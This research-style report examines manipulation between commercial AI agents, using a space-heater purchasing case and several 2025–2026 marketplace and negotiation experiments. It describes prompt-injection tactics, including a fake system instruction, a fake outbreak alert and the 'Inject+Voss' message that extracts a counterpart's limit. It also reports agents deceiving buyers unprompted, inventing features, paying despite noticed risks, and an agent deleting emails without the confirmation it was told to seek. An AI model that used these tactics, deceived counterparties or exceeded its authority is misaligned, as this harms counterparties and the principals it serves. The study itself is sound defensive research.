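# Manipulation between AI agents from different companies: evidence, protocols, market rules and responsibility

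## What manipulation between agents means and who the parties are

An AI agent is software that uses a language model to take actions, such as sending messages, placing orders or making payments. Companies now sell agents to consumers and businesses, and agents from different companies have begun to deal with one another, for example when a buyer's agent looks for a product that a seller's agent offers. Manipulation between agents occurs when one agent gets another to act by using a falsehood, hidden instructions or a known weakness in the other's model, rather than by giving true and relevant reasons. The harm falls on the people behind the agents or on third parties.

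An agent can complete a task that a chatbot would only help with. In *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*, Ortutay (2026) explains that a chatbot helps to draft an email, while an agent could in theory receive a colleague's message, work out a reply and send it. *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem* (Tang and Saadé, 2026), a paper for a US think tank, defines agents as goal-directed software that plans, acts and corrects itself over many steps, using tools and with some autonomy. Older automation, such as trading bots and ad-buying platforms, chose from a fixed set of actions, so an observer could mostly list in advance what it might do and how it might fail, which nobody can do for an agent. A seller can do little to influence a price-comparison script except change the price, but can try to influence an agent with lies, pleas or commands because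 the agent reads ordinary prose.

Tang and Saadé also warn against confusing two meanings of "agent". In computer science an agent is a piece of software, while in law it is someone with authority to act for another party, whose acts may bind that party. Software does not gain this legal status just because engineers call it an agent.

### The parties and how they connect

An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. The deployer puts the agent to work and sets its instructions and limits, and is often the principal too. The vendor builds and supplies the agent. The agent runs on a language model, which may come from another company, the model developer. If agents meet on a shared site, a marketplace operator runs the site and sets the terms for taking part. When two agents deal with each other, each is the other's counterparty agent.

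One company or person can fill several of these roles. Meta is both vendor and model developer of Muse, its personal agent, and the consumer who sets Muse up is both principal and deployer. In business, the roles are more easily split among companies. For example, a retailer may rent a buying agent from a software firm that pays a third company for the model.

When two companies' agents trade, the buyer has a contract with its agent's vendor, and the vendor has one with the model developer. The seller's side has a similar chain. The only agreements between the two sides may be the sale itself and the marketplace terms that both deployers accepted. A buyer whose agent was manipulated will therefore often have no contract with the company that built the other agent. The buyer also did not choose that agent and cannot inspect it.

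### Agents in use at the end of 2026

Meta launched Muse in the United States on 8 September 2026. CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026) reports that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada set up accounts within a month and a half. Meta's *Introducing Muse* describes an agent that opens a browser, fills out forms and negotiates for its user, for instance to sell a car for more or to lower a bill. Muse asks the user before it sends an email or makes a purchase, and a separate agent, the Sentinel, must approve whatever Muse sends to the internet. For payment, Muse can use Link, a wallet from the payments company Stripe, which generates a one-time card to hide the real card details.

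OpenAI's dots work in a similar way. They browse the web, send emails and make purchases through whatever accounts the user connects, and on 2 December 2026 OpenAI extended them from its $100-a-month plan to its $20 one (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). In one example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a television drops $300 in price a few weeks after the user bought it. The dot checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves. Users decide what a dot may do on its own, according to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026).

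These controls deal mainly with agents that act without permission, and do less about agents that ask for permission based on false information. A user who approves a purchase because a seller's agent misinformed Muse has still approved it. According to Meta, Link's purchase protections cover lost and damaged items, price drops and returns, so a deceived consumer might well get the money back. Meta's list does not include injuries caused by the product.

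The account figures don't show how often Muse or a dot meets another company's agent. Today the other party may be a web page or a human clerk. But Stewart Gloster, Dhamani and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Issues Could Make or Break Agentic Commerce*, describe businesses that are starting to use their own agents to handle customers and make transactions. They expect retailers, banks, insurers and travel platforms to deal increasingly with software that represents customers. They add that automated decisions can benefit sellers and platforms at the user's expense.

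The user's own vendor can be part of that problem. Meta plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them complete a sale (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*). Azhar (2026), in *Your agent, whose interests?*, sees a possible conflict of interest in Muse, because a digital butler that works stands between its user and everything the user buys. A vendor that earns money from completed sales has less reason to make its agent hard to persuade. However, that is a fault in the agent's loyalty, and it can exist without manipulation from the other side.

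### Open agent markets

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, gives the fullest description of where this might lead. It uses the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets in which agents transact with one another, and it classifies these economies by origin and permeability. Somebody may design the market on purpose, or it may emerge because many people adopt agents at the same time. Permeability is the degree to which events inside the market affect the human economy outside it, and the reverse. Tomašev and colleagues expect the default outcome to be an accidental and highly permeable market. At the extreme, agents would be taking part in the economy that already exists.

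One of their examples concerns two holidaymakers whose assistants are trying to book the same accommodation for the same date. Each assistant has its user's preferences (one cares about the beach, the other about public transport) and bargains with a third agent that handles the booking. One assistant may let the other have the booking in return for a payment, which it can then spend on something its user wants more. The arrangement is efficient if the assistants report honestly, but nothing in it forces them to do so.

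Permeability allows bad behaviour inside the market to cause losses outside it. Tomašev and colleagues note that agents may learn to find and exploit weaknesses in other agents. Such conduct is a research finding in a sealed test environment but fraud in a permeable market. No single company can seal the market, because permeability results from the choices of everyone who connects an agent to a bank account or a shop. Their paper is an argument about design, reports no experiments, and predates both Muse and Dots. The launch of these two consumer agents, which pay through ordinary cards and accounts, fits the paper's forecast of a permeable market but does not show how large the trade between agents will become.

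In an open agent ecosystem, agents from different vendors and owners can find and deal with each other without one company controlling them all. This requires shared technical rules, such as Agent2Agent, a protocol for messages between agents, but there is no comparable shared practice for testing. In an essay on interacting agents, SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, observed that most safety evaluations take place inside individual laboratories, and that no framework required or enabled laboratories to examine what happens when their agents interact.

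### Persuasion, hard bargaining and manipulation

In an invented case, a retailer wants 100 space heaters before winter. Its buying agent, from one software company, deals with a supplier's selling agent, from another, on a marketplace that a third company runs. The buying agent orders the heaters at $90 each, for a total of $9,000.

Much of what the supplier's agent might do to win that order is unobjectionable. It can point to a longer warranty or send a genuine test report. This is honest persuasion because the reasons are true and bear on whether the heater is worth buying. Hard bargaining is also legitimate. The supplier's agent may refuse to go below $90, keep quiet about the supplier's willingness to accept $80, or threaten to walk away from a retailer with empty shelves. The retailer pays more than it might have, but its agent still has accurate information about the goods. Manipulation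 depends on the means used, so a bad price is poor evidence of it. Tomašev and colleagues cite early research in which more capable assistants negotiated better deals for their users, so a lopsided result may show only that one side had the better negotiator.

In variant one of the case, the supplier's agent presents a false safety certificate. This is manipulation by false statement, and it would work on a human buyer too. The buying agent could reason correctly and still order the heaters because the information it relies on is false, so protection has to come from outside the conversation. Tomašev and colleagues suggest verifiable credentials, which are digital attestations that an issuer signs, a seller's agent holds and a buyer's agent checks. The signature proves who issued the certificate and that nobody has altered it since. It doesn't prove that the issuer tested the heaters, so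 the buyer must still decide whether to trust the issuer.

In variant two, the supplier's agent falsely claims that the price will lapse in ten minutes, and the buying agent orders without comparing offers or checking the safety papers. This case falls under two forms of manipulation because the supplier's agent lies and also exploits a weakness in the buyer's model, which gives urgency too much weight. The lie is not about the heaters, and a steady buyer would lose little by letting the ten minutes pass. Tomašev and colleagues list other weaknesses of models: a tendency to invent facts, a tendency to agree with whoever is speaking, and susceptibility to adversarial inputs. They add that models that learned from human decisions may have picked up human biases. A seller who discovers such a weakness can use it against every agent that runs on the same model.

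In variant three, the supplier's message contains a hidden instruction to ignore other bids. Security researchers call this prompt injection, meaning text in an agent's input that the agent treats as an instruction. Stewart Gloster and colleagues explain that this is possible because the system passes the user's request to the model together with other material, such as profile data, memory and third-party content, and the model's output can then trigger an action. If an email contains an order to send mailbox credentials to a stranger, the model may treat the order as the user's own. They cite the programmer Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta" of conditions that make this dangerous: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate with the outside. A buying agent can hardly avoid any of these, because it knows the retailer's budget and has to read and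 answer suppliers' messages.

Tomašev and colleagues use the phrase "agent traps" for websites and other inputs designed to subvert agents, and they expect such traps to lure agents into unauthorised spending or contracts. Agents can also cause harm without being manipulated. Stewart Gloster and colleagues recount that Summer Yue, a director at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, had told an agent to confirm before acting on her inbox, but the inbox was so large that the agent lost track of the instruction and began deleting emails en masse. After a bad purchase, the record may look much the same whether the agent was manipulated or made a mistake on its own.

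People can disagree about what these definitions cover, including when silence counts as manipulation. Few would object if the supplier's agent concealed its lowest acceptable price, but most would object if it concealed a thermostat fault that it had on record. A bluff falls between these cases. "Ninety is the lowest I can go" may be false, but human negotiators expect such claims and discount them. A bluff is manipulation under a strict reading of the definition, but not under a reading that follows commercial custom. It is unclear what custom software should follow when it has no shared history of haggling.

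It is even harder to say what counts as exploiting a weakness when every statement is true. Suppose the buyer's model tends to favour the offer it reads first, and the supplier's agent makes sure to reply first. Shops do something comparable when they put expensive brands at eye level. Philosophers have long disagreed over whether manipulation between people requires a trick or whether pressure can be enough, and the same disagreement applies when an agent repeats a true deadline twenty times. It can also be unclear whether an instruction counts as hidden. A product page might openly advise visiting agents to consider a certain heater before the rest. Any human can read the line, but its author wrote it for software that may obey it.

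The hardest question is whether manipulation requires a person who meant to mislead. The supplier may have told its agent only to sell as many heaters as possible, and the agent may have started using false deadlines because they worked. The definition here depends on the means used, so the invented deadline counts as manipulation whether a person or the agent thought of it. A definition that required human intent to mislead would exclude this case. Neither definition settles who should be held responsible.

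### Who might answer for the heater

The retailer sells the heaters, and one injures a customer. The customer's injury is one loss, and the money the retailer spent on stock it can no longer sell is another. The link between manipulation and injury also depends on the variant. A false safety certificate bears directly on the danger. With the invented deadline or the hidden instruction, someone would have to show that the buying agent would have chosen a safer heater if it had been given more time or a fair look at the other bids.

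Tomašev and colleagues name seven possible sources of harm from an agent: the underlying model, the software around it, faulty data in the request, a malicious user, hacking by other agents, misalignment that arises from the interaction itself, and faulty safeguards. They think who is liable may depend on the root cause and on whether anyone can establish it. They also propose that the law treat a coordinated group of agents as one accountable entity, much as it treats a corporation. That may suit agents that work as a team, but it fits the heater order badly because those two agents were bargaining against each other for owners with opposite interests in the outcome. Tang and Saadé think existing law on agency, products and contracts offers only partial guidance. They want records that let investigators reconstruct both what happened and how authority passed through a system.

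The supplier is the most obvious party to hold responsible. It deployed the agent that misled the buyer, received the $9,000, and was in the best position to know whether anyone had tested its heaters. There is also a case for holding the retailer, the other deployer, responsible, because the customer dealt with nobody else. The retailer decided to let software buy electrical goods, set the software's limits and put the heaters on sale. It could have required a person to check the safety papers.

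The vendor of the supplier's selling agent is another party. If the agent invents deadlines without being instructed to, the vendor could have found that behavior in testing and removed it for all its customers at once, whereas a single supplier might never notice it. The vendor of the buying agent sold the retailer a product for dealing with strangers. Prompt injection is a familiar danger, and a buying agent that lets a seller's message override its owner's instructions arguably fails at the job the retailer paid for.

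Both vendors may have built their agents on models from other companies. The strongest reason to hold a model's developer responsible is that some weaknesses, such as giving too much weight to urgency, lie in the model itself and recur in every product that uses it, and the developer is the one able to retrain it. The same reasoning applies to a selling agent's model if it readily produces false claims when its task is to sell. The two agents may also run on the same model, in which case one developer supplied the model for both the agent that deceives and the agent that is deceived.

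Unlike the companies discussed so far, the marketplace operator has a relationship with both sides. It decides which agents to admit and can require proof of certificates before a listing appears. If messages pass through its systems, it may also be able to see the same false deadline go out to fifty buyers, each of whom sees it only once. The payment network knows far less about the heaters, but it controls the money. It can refuse or delay a suspicious payment, and it may be able to reverse one after the supplier has stopped answering.

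## Sellers' agents that mislead buyers' agents: the Magentic Marketplace tests

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market in which AI agents do all the buying and selling. The team, most of whom work at Microsoft, released the software in October 2025 so that others could run their own tests. Each customer's agent finds a business, asks it questions and pays, while each business's agent answers and makes offers. The researchers know what every customer wants and what every business sells, so they can calculate how much a customer loses from a bad choice.

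In this market, only customers' agents can search the list of businesses and pay for proposals, and only business agents can send order proposals, which list items and prices. Both can send text messages and collect new ones. The customers and businesses are invented, and the businesses are either Mexican restaurants or contractors. For example, one customer wants crispy flautas at a place with outdoor seating and live music, and the customer's agent has to find out which restaurants offer all three. One version of the market has 33 customers and 99 businesses, and a larger version has 100 customers and 300 businesses. The team ran each experiment five times.

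### How the market scores a purchase

The score for a purchase is the customer's utility, in dollars:

utility = value × fit − price

Fit is 1 if the purchase includes every item and amenity the customer needs, and 0 if anything is missing. Value is twice the average price of the needed items. If those items cost $11 on average, the value is $22. A customer who pays $11 for a meal that fits gains 22 × 1 − 11 = $11. If the customer needs outdoor seating and the restaurant has none, the customer loses $11 (22 × 0 − 11). Finding the same meal for $9 would add only $2, so an agent helps the customer much more by checking the amenities than by looking for a lower price. The market has no refunds, reviews or ratings, so the customer bears the whole loss from a bad purchase and the business keeps the money.

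When sellers' agents were honest and the market gave each customer's agent the three best-matching businesses, the better models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, came close to the highest possible total utility. Longer lists of search results lowered total utility. In the larger restaurant market, going from 3 results to 100 reduced it by 4.3% with GPT-4o and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.

### Five tactics and who fell for them

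To test manipulation, the team rewrote the descriptions that businesses show to customers' agents. In the control version, a restaurant describes its food without tricks. Three other versions use falsehoods that could also work on people. One invents credentials, such as a Michelin Guide listing. Another fakes popularity with a claim of 50,000 satisfied customers and an invented review. The third spreads fear about rivals by warning of food poisoning at nearby restaurants.

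The last two versions are prompt injections. The basic one pretends that the description has ended and adds a fake system instruction to choose this restaurant whatever else the agent finds. The strong one poses as an emergency alert and tells agents not to contact the competitors, citing a made-up disease outbreak and fraud investigation. Because it combines a command with false statements about rivals, the effects of the two can't be separated in the results.

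Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected by any of the five manipulations. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash also resisted them well, usually sending the manipulator an average of less than one payment out of a possible three. The exception was Gemini under the strong injection, where it averaged 1.6 payments in the restaurant tests. GPT-4o, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B and Alibaba's small Qwen3-4B did much worse. Under prompt injection, they often sent all their payments to the manipulator, and ordinary persuasion tactics also increased the manipulator's share. Fake credentials and fake popularity worked especially well on GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B. Qwen3-14B rarely paid the manipulator, but only because it rarely managed to pay any seller.

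An agent may make few payments because it ignores awards and customer counts, not because it recognised the lie. The experiment can't separate these explanations because it had no version in which a restaurant truthfully claimed an award. With the space heaters, ignoring every safety certificate would protect a buying agent from false ones but also prevent it from using genuine ones to choose the safer heater.

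Counting payments also can't measure how much stronger a sales claim might be once it wins nearly every time. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) addressed this in *A Cue's Hidden Price* by measuring the price increase a claim could offset. They showed a model two matched products, added one sentence to the first or second product's description, and raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. For GPT-4o, a sentence calling the product a best-seller with over 10,000 customers offset a price increase of 12.9%, and an expert recommendation offset 19.8%. For Claude Sonnet, the figures were 1.8% and 1.6%. A claim that only a few were left in stock offset 2% or less on every model they could measure. That is mildly reassuring for a buyer who faces an invented deadline, though the test used only one wording.

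Buecheler and colleagues treated all these sentences as true, so the effects are not evidence of deception, but they show how much a seller could gain by inventing such a sentence. If the 12.9% premium for headphones also applied to heaters, a GPT-4o buyer would choose a "best-seller" heater at about $101.60 over an identical one at $90 half the time.

### The first offer usually wins

The most general weakness in Microsoft's market was that sellers could win business by replying quickly, without lying. Customers' agents accepted the first proposal they received between 60% and 100% of the time, while later proposals often had almost no chance. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of replying first at 10 to 30 times, but it was only 4.5 times for GPT-4.1 when hiring contractors, since it took the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3%. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the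 first proposal every time in some conditions, even though Sonnet 4.5 was the hardest model to deceive.

A seller needs only a fast agent to exploit this. Suppose the retailer's buying agent asks three suppliers about heaters. One supplier's agent immediately sends a complete, accurate proposal at $90 each. A second supplier would sell the same heater for $82, but its agent first asks about delivery dates. If the buying agent accepts the first adequate proposal, the retailer spends $800 more than necessary on 100 heaters, even though no supplier's agent said anything false. A rule against replying quickly would make little sense, because fast replies are also good service. Bansal and colleagues warn that businesses in such a market would gain more from faster replies than from better products.

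A marketplace could hold proposals for a minute and deliver them together. This would reduce the problem but not quite end it, because some models also favour whatever they read first in a list. Microsoft found little of this in the stronger models when it varied the order of search results. But in the price experiments by Buecheler and colleagues, GPT-4o picked the first of two products 56.3% of the time, and about 65% of the time when little else separated them. For models that take price into account, the first position was worth at most 3.2% of the price. *PriceBench* (2026), a test of travel-booking agents, checks for order effects first, because an agent's choices can't reveal its preferences if they depend on the order of the options.

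Training may help too. In an example from *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026), an untrained selling agent fixed on the buyer with the highest opening bid, $10.50, and never approached another buyer who could have paid $40.11. After training, the agent tested all three buyers before settling on one, and captured 84.7% of the available gain instead of 1.5%. This only hints at what training could do for a buying agent that takes the first proposal, because the agent here was a seller choosing among buyers and the bids differed slightly.

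Even without deceiving a buyer's agent, a seller could use its conversation to estimate how much the user would pay, then set a higher price. In *When Agents Shop for You*, Alavi and Nozari (2026) gave a buying agent a description of its user, such as a consultant who travels often, but no budget. Another model then read the agent's conversation with a seller and estimated the most the user would pay. Across users with limits from $50 to $500, the estimate rose by about a dollar for each extra dollar in the true limit, although individual estimates were off by $48 on average. When the agent instead had a secret budget and no description, the estimate rose by only 21 cents per dollar. Removing personal details from the transcript barely helped, because the agent's questions still reflected the kind of person it was shopping for.

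### What newer buying agents do

The Microsoft tests leave several gaps. The manipulative descriptions were static, so sellers could not adjust a failed tactic, and agents did not learn from earlier purchases. The researchers wrote the lies themselves, so the tests did not show whether a seller's agent would lie on its own. The data were synthetic, and vendors have since replaced the models. Tests from 2026 partly fill these gaps, but they use different markets and measures, so their percentages can't be compared with Microsoft's to show a trend.

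*ScamWorld* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested six newer models on rebuilt copies of 363 real scam websites, including fake shops, investment schemes and rental listings. Each agent was given an ordinary errand. The agents faced websites rather than other agents, but the buyer's problem is much the same. GPT-5.6 Luna went through with the payment or other harmful step on 11% of the sites, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Qwen3.8 Flash each on 18%, Kimi K3 on 23%, Gemini 3.8 Flash on 26% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on 35%. Several of these are their makers' smaller, cheaper models. Every site showed a sign of the fraud before the final step, because the team added one where the original page had none, so scams that hide their terms better might do more damage.

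The agents went ahead with 28% of scams that asked for a payment, but only 2% of those that asked for login details, card details or access to a cryptocurrency wallet.

When asked directly whether a site was a scam, the same models identified 97% of the scams. This doesn't show that they noticed those risks while running the errand, but in 45% of the cases where an agent was deceived, it had mentioned a specific risk before going ahead. One agent questioned a $150 deposit to a private owner, described on the page as not counting toward the rent, and then paid it. Agents that voiced a concern and paid anyway usually gave the user's request as the reason, and some treated a spending limit as approval for unexpected fees. A retailer that lets its agent spend up to $9,000 has not agreed to every charge a supplier might add below that figure, but the payment will look authorised if the agent interprets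 the limit that way.

Wu and colleagues added a sentence to the user's request saying that some websites may be scams and the agent should check before paying. This warning reduced deception by 24 percentage points in the three models they tested it on, but it also reduced successful purchases on legitimate sites by 3 points. Telling the agents that the payments were real and irreversible changed almost nothing.

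However, warnings do not always work. In *One Polluted Page Is Enough*, Luo and Chen (2026) replaced real products with fake ones in the web pages that 12 models read before making recommendations. Altering one page led models to recommend the fake up to 27% of the time, and altering all three top pages raised this to 73.8%. Telling the models to be sceptical could make them more vulnerable. One plausible reason for the difference is that the scam sites always contained something suspicious, whereas a fake product on an otherwise genuine page may give a wary agent nothing suspicious to notice.

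False claims about rivals, the third of Microsoft's tactics, still work on many agents when the seller states them calmly. Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Standing, Not Truth*, tested software agents that had to choose between two packages of code. One publisher's description contained one calm, false statement about the competing package. This changed 50.7% of decisions across thirteen agents, and the rate for individual models ranged from none to almost all. The statement contains no instruction, so defences that look for hidden instructions treat it as ordinary marketing. When it was labelled as the competitor's own statement, the attack still succeeded in all 72 cases, and the agent repeated the label while relying on the claim.

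Louck and colleagues propose checking whether a speaker is entitled to make a claim, which is easier than checking whether the claim is true. A seller may describe its own product but may not declare that a rival's has been discontinued, and the marketplace's operator already knows who owns each listing. When the check was used to decide which listings to edit, it stopped 130 of 131 attacks that would otherwise have succeeded and changed none of 348 honest choices. It would not stop the false safety certificate, because the supplier is entitled to make claims about its own heaters.

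### Sellers that exaggerate on their own

In the experiments so far, people supplied the deception, but in *Toolflation*, Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026) let the sellers' agents write their own tool descriptions. They took ten real data-collection tools for Amazon and ten for Instagram, and first ran every tool on every question to learn what each could deliver. They then gave each tool a selling agent whose only stated objective was to be selected more often in the next round. The buyers were two coding agents, Claude Code running Opus 5 and Codex running GPT-5.6 Sol, and they saw only the descriptions.

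All five models that ran the selling agents began to promise data that their tools did not reliably return. On Amazon, the original descriptions contained 0.4 such promises on average. After nineteen rounds of rewriting, the average was between 0.9 and 1.6 for four of the models, and buyers still mostly found a tool that worked. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, the average reached 5.6. Those sellers copied one another until their descriptions were nearly alike, and the buyers' success rate fell from 89% to about 30%, close to the 28% expected from random choice. Buyers could not tell the tools apart and were in effect choosing at random, taking the first one in a shuffled list 61% to 79% of the time.

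Better reasoning would not have helped these buyers, because they lacked the information they needed. An honest competitor also lost orders. The best Amazon tool's share fell from about 63% under the original descriptions to 11% after the Gemini sellers rewrote theirs. Tang and colleagues suggest that the marketplace, which can observe its tools at work, should publish what each tool returns next to what its seller promises.

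Instructing the sellers to be honest has had mixed results. In the tool market, adding one sentence that asked them to claim only what their tools return left the Gemini sellers exaggerating only mildly. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that models under competitive pressure in a simulated shop invented product features in 63% to 80% of listings despite such an instruction. In any case, the seller writes the instructions, and the buyer has no way of knowing what they are.

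Yang and colleagues therefore designed a penalty that a marketplace could apply using complaints alone. It ignores complaint rates up to about 7.5%, since some satisfied customers complain by mistake, and lowers the seller's reputation for anything above that. The penalty grows with reputation, because buyers check a trusted seller's claims less. With their settings, a seller with a perfect rating loses 4.6 times as much reputation as one with the lowest rating for the same excess complaints. The penalty, combined with a prompt that makes the selling agent reflect whenever its rating falls, sharply reduced invented features. But it depends on buyers noticing that they were misled. For example, buyers won't complain about a heater's false safety certificate until the heater fails, when a customer may already be hurt.

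Longer simulations include repeated dealing, which Microsoft's market lacked. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026), for example, buyers discover a product's true quality only after paying, and can use seller ratings in later rounds. In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026) studied a year of simulated trading among rival vending businesses whose agents had no instructions about honesty or deception. They classed 12.6% of 2,583 emails between the agents as misaligned, mostly for containing false factual claims. More capable models were neither more nor less honest. An agent was more likely to send a misaligned email when it was short of stock or had just received one.

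The profit from cheating depends heavily on whether buyers can inspect items before paying. *BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) simulated a second-hand market with 100 agents and tested five models as traders. The ordinary instructions told agents to list only what they owned and to describe it truthfully, but all five models still tried to promise the same item to more than one buyer. Items were missing or in worse condition than described in 15.4% of the tested sellers' deals, although both sides had confirmed those deals as complete. When the researchers told the agents to exploit other traders, the share rose to 33.4%. GPT-5.4's share rose from 13.9% to 55.5%, while GPT-5.5's barely changed.

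Cheating raised the average agent's earnings from $20 to $33 a week, mostly through sales of goods the seller never had. Wang and colleagues then recalculated the earnings on the assumption that any inspection before payment would expose the problem and the buyer would refuse the item. The gain almost vanished: agents earned $17.65 a week under ordinary instructions and $18.18 under instructions to exploit. Goods sent by post had no inspection step. A retailer that orders heaters from a distant supplier also has no chance to inspect them before paying, and even if its staff could examine a heater, they could not see whether anyone had tested it.

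## Bargaining between agents: the MIT competition and Anthropic's two markets

The sellers in those simulated shops mostly made claims, which a buyer could believe or ignore. In a negotiation both sides make offers, and an agent can cost its owner money even if nobody lies to it, by asking for too little, conceding too quickly or revealing the most it is allowed to pay. Experiments at MIT, Anthropic and Stanford measured how much an agent's instructions and its model affect the deal it gets. The tactics that worked included both tricks and ordinary skill, so the results also help show where manipulation begins.

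### What the MIT competition rewarded

In early 2025, researchers at MIT invited people to write instructions for negotiating agents, then had the agents bargain with one another (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025, *Advancing AI Negotiations*). The 278 entrants came from more than 40 countries and ranged from students to practitioners. The researchers ran every agent on the same small OpenAI model, GPT-4o-mini, and told each one to act as though it knew nothing about negotiation beyond what its entrant had written, so differences between the agents come from the instructions.

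In a preliminary round, 254 agents bargained over the price of a used table. Entrants saw how their agents had done and could revise them, and 197 agents went on to the final. There, each agent met every other agent twice, once in each role, in each of three scenarios: the price of a used chair, a rental contract and an employment contract. The two rounds included 180,098 negotiations in total.

For the chair, an agent's gain depended on what its side could get elsewhere, for example from a used-furniture shop:

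seller's gain = price − seller's best alternative

buyer's gain = buyer's best alternative − price

Suppose the supplier of the space heaters could sell them elsewhere for $80 each, and the retailer could buy them elsewhere for $100. Any price between $80 and $100 leaves both better off than no deal, and they negotiate over how to divide the $20 difference. At $90, each side gains $10 per heater.

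The two contracts had several terms that the sides cared about to different degrees, so the sides could raise their combined score if each gave way on the terms that mattered less to it. An agent could earn up to 3,500 points and received 500 if the talks failed. The contest also rewarded speed and the impression an agent left on its counterpart. AI agents filled in the questionnaires about that impression. In a separate check, such ratings correlated at 0.58 with those of human negotiators.

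Walsh reports in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that many entrants assumed a ruthless agent would do best. Those who entered both rounds made their agents colder and more dominant, on average, for the final. To test whether this helped, Vaccaro and colleagues had another model, GPT-4.5, rate every set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and for dominance (firmness in pressing one's own interests). An agent could score high on both. The table shows their estimates of how much more or less an agent earned for every 50 extra points of warmth.

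| | Chair price | Employment contract | Rental contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| All negotiations | +$3 | +112 points | +226 points |
| Only negotiations that ended in a deal | −$1 (not statistically significant) | −33 points | −90 points |

Warm agents earned more overall because they closed more deals, although they got slightly worse terms in those deals. A rental deal was worth about 2,750 points to each side on average, and failed talks left each side with 500. At those values, an agent that gives up 90 points per deal still earns more if its share of successful talks rises from the average of 63% to 66%. Agents had room to close more deals, since 37% of the rental talks and 32% of the chair talks ended without agreement.

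Dominance helped too, but only with price. In the chair negotiations, 50 extra points of dominance were worth about $3, the same as 50 points of warmth, and about $4 when the talks ended in a deal. Dominance had no measurable effect on earnings in the two contract negotiations when failed talks were included.

Warmth and dominance together accounted for 1% or less of the variation in what agents earned, even though average gains in the chair negotiations ranged from $9.80 for the worst agent to $49.13 for the best. Entrants also chose the tone of their agents' instructions themselves, so warm instructions may have differed from cold ones in other ways that helped, such as how carefully they were written.

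Two entries show how tone worked in practice. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes an agent called "The Art of the Deal", which had instructions to use ruthless tactics and disregard fairness. Other agents often walked away from it, so it struggled even to claim value for itself. "Therapist 2.0" had instructions to act as a therapist and build rapport, then use everything it learned by listening to get as much as possible out of the deal. It did well on nearly every measure.

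Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, told Walsh that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, because that side may keep negotiating however badly the other behaves. A retailer with empty shelves in November is in roughly that position.

Therapist 2.0 is a borderline case of manipulation. Asking a counterpart what it needs is good negotiating, and both sides may gain from it. For example, a supplier's agent that learns the retailer cares most about delivery dates can offer faster delivery for a higher price. But an agent that poses as a sympathetic listener to learn its counterpart's weaknesses creates a false impression of its purpose. Most human buyers expect this from a salesperson, as they expect bluffing, but a model may not.

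### Tricking a counterpart into revealing its limit

One of the agents that claimed the most value, "Inject+Voss", combined a prompt injection with a question that human negotiators use. It first sent its counterpart a message that looked like a system instruction. The message asked for three offers, from an opening offer to a best and final one, and falsely said that the sender would not see the answer. A counterpart that complied revealed the most it would concede.

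The second step came from Chris Voss, who wrote a popular book on negotiation. Whenever the counterpart made an offer that was worse for the agent than the limit the counterpart had disclosed, the agent asked how it was supposed to do that. The question invites the other side to reconsider without making a counteroffer. It is legitimate on its own, and when the counterpart's limit is secret, it tests whether the counterpart will concede more. Here, the agent already knew the limit and could keep asking until the price reached it.

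In the heater case, a buying agent could use this method on the supplier. If the supplier's agent lists $80 as its final offer, the buying agent can confidently refuse $90, $87 and $83, and the supplier earns $1,000 less on 100 heaters than it would at $90. Buyers' agents can therefore manipulate sellers' agents, as well as the reverse. The supplier might never find out, because it had authorised a price of $80 and the order looks like the result of hard bargaining.

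Inject+Voss did not win the competition. Its counterparts' ratings of the impression it left put it in the bottom 12% of agents, and those ratings counted toward the overall ranking. The winner, "NegoMate", made its model reason step by step about its goals, the value of each term and its walkaway point before making offers. The agent that earned the most points in the contract talks used the same method, kept its reasoning hidden from its counterparts, and received their second-highest ratings. Preparation thus beat trickery under the contest's rules, which penalized agents for leaving a bad impression. But a buyer that deals only once with a distant supplier loses nothing if the supplier's software rates it poorly, and Vaccaro and colleagues note that they studied only single encounters.

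GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024, so the success of this injection is weak evidence about current agents. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) tested 17 newer open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, as negotiators for a simulated person. When the other side's message contained an injected instruction to reveal identity details or accept an offer, the models followed it in 5% to 57% of cases, depending on the model. Liu ran the models with little or no reasoning before each reply and did not test the strongest commercial models, but businesses that want cheap agents may well choose models like the ones tested.

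Many of Liu's models also revealed their user's limit without being tricked. They disclosed the most the user would pay, or the least the user would accept, in 2% to 80% of negotiations. To measure the effect, Liu took a simple rule-based negotiator that captured 70% of the available gain on average and added one sentence stating its limit. Its gain fell to zero because the other side offered exactly that limit and refused to move. Liu designed this counterparty to be harsher than today's models, which often fail to exploit a limit they have learned. A more capable seller's agent would behave more like Liu's counterparty.

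### When one side has the better model

The MIT team held the model constant and varied the instructions. In December 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran an experiment in which the models varied and the goods were real. *Project Deal* (2026) describes how 69 employees in Anthropic's San Francisco office let Claude agents trade personal belongings on their behalf. Each employee had a $100 budget and a short interview with Claude about what to sell, what to buy and how to negotiate. The agents then posted listings and haggled in the company's chat system for a week. They closed deals without consulting the employees, and Anthropic says it does not think people should deploy agents this way.

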